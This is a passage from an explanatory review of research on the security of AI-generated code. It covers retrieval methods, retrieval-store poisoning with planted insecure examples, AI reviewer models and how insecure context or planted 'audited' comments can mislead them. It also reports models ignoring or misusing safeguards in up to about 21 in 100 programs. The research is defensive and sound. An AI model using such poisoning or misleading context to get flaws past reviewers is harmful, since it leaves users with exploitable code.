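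The method achieved 45% of the improvement that the expert-chosen code produced. (The paper's text gives this as 4%, which doesn't match its table.) The method barely reduced the share of programs that were correct but exploitable, from 44.3% to 43.1%. Much of its benefit came from models writing secure, working code where they would otherwise have written code that failed.

The safeguards themselves seem to explain most of the gain. In a follow-up with three models, removing them from the retrieved code cut the gain from 6.0 points to 1.2. The method helped most where the rules were specific to the project. On access-control tasks, it raised the secure pass rate from 2.0% to 9.3%, while CodeGuarder, which supplies general security advice, reached 3.1%. On memory-safety tasks, where general advice applies more widely, CodeGuarder did slightly better.

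Some evidence suggests that security-aware retrieval reduces imitation. With ordinary retrieval methods, about 9 in 100 programs were exploitable and closely resembled an insecure example in the context, compared with about 4 in 100 with the two security-aware methods. However, the share of programs in which the model ignored or misused a safeguard rose from about 11 in 100 to about 21 in 100.

None of these tasks involved an attacker. When Gadey and colleagues planted examples in a retrieval store, CodeGuarder prevented some of the flaws, but many remained. The data-flow method hasn't been tested this way. It also selected the model's context in advance, whereas an agent free to explore the project could still open the insecure file.

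### Review by a second model

A second model that didn't write the code can review it, and can be told to look only for flaws. This ought to help, because agents found many flaws in their own code when Sun and colleagues asked them to review it. But the AI reviewers in experiments by Munir and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues were far from reliable.

Adding reviewers has diminishing returns because they tend to miss the same flaws. Together, the judge and the two static tools that Munir and colleagues tested caught 78.4% of the flawed programs. If they had missed programs independently of one another, they would have caught about 85%.

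The material that misleads the agent could also mislead a reviewer. If the reviewer sees several functions without a permission check, it may conclude that leaving the check out of the new function follows the project's convention. Keeping those functions out of its context avoids this, but the reviewer may then not know that the project requires permission checks.

One result suggests that code-review models can resist some false claims. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* describes a 2026 study by Thornton in which planted comments stating that code had already been audited didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight models. A reviewer can check such a claim by reading the code, but an insecure example contains no claim to check and influences the reviewer only by making a flaw look normal.

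Reviewers might do better with a narrower question, and Yu and colleagues suggest asking whether a safeguard that the agent has found actually protects the untrusted value. The reviewer would have to check when the safeguard runs, as well as whether it is there, since some of the OpenEMR programs checked the right permission too late. Yu and colleagues propose this as future work and haven't measured how many flaws it would catch.
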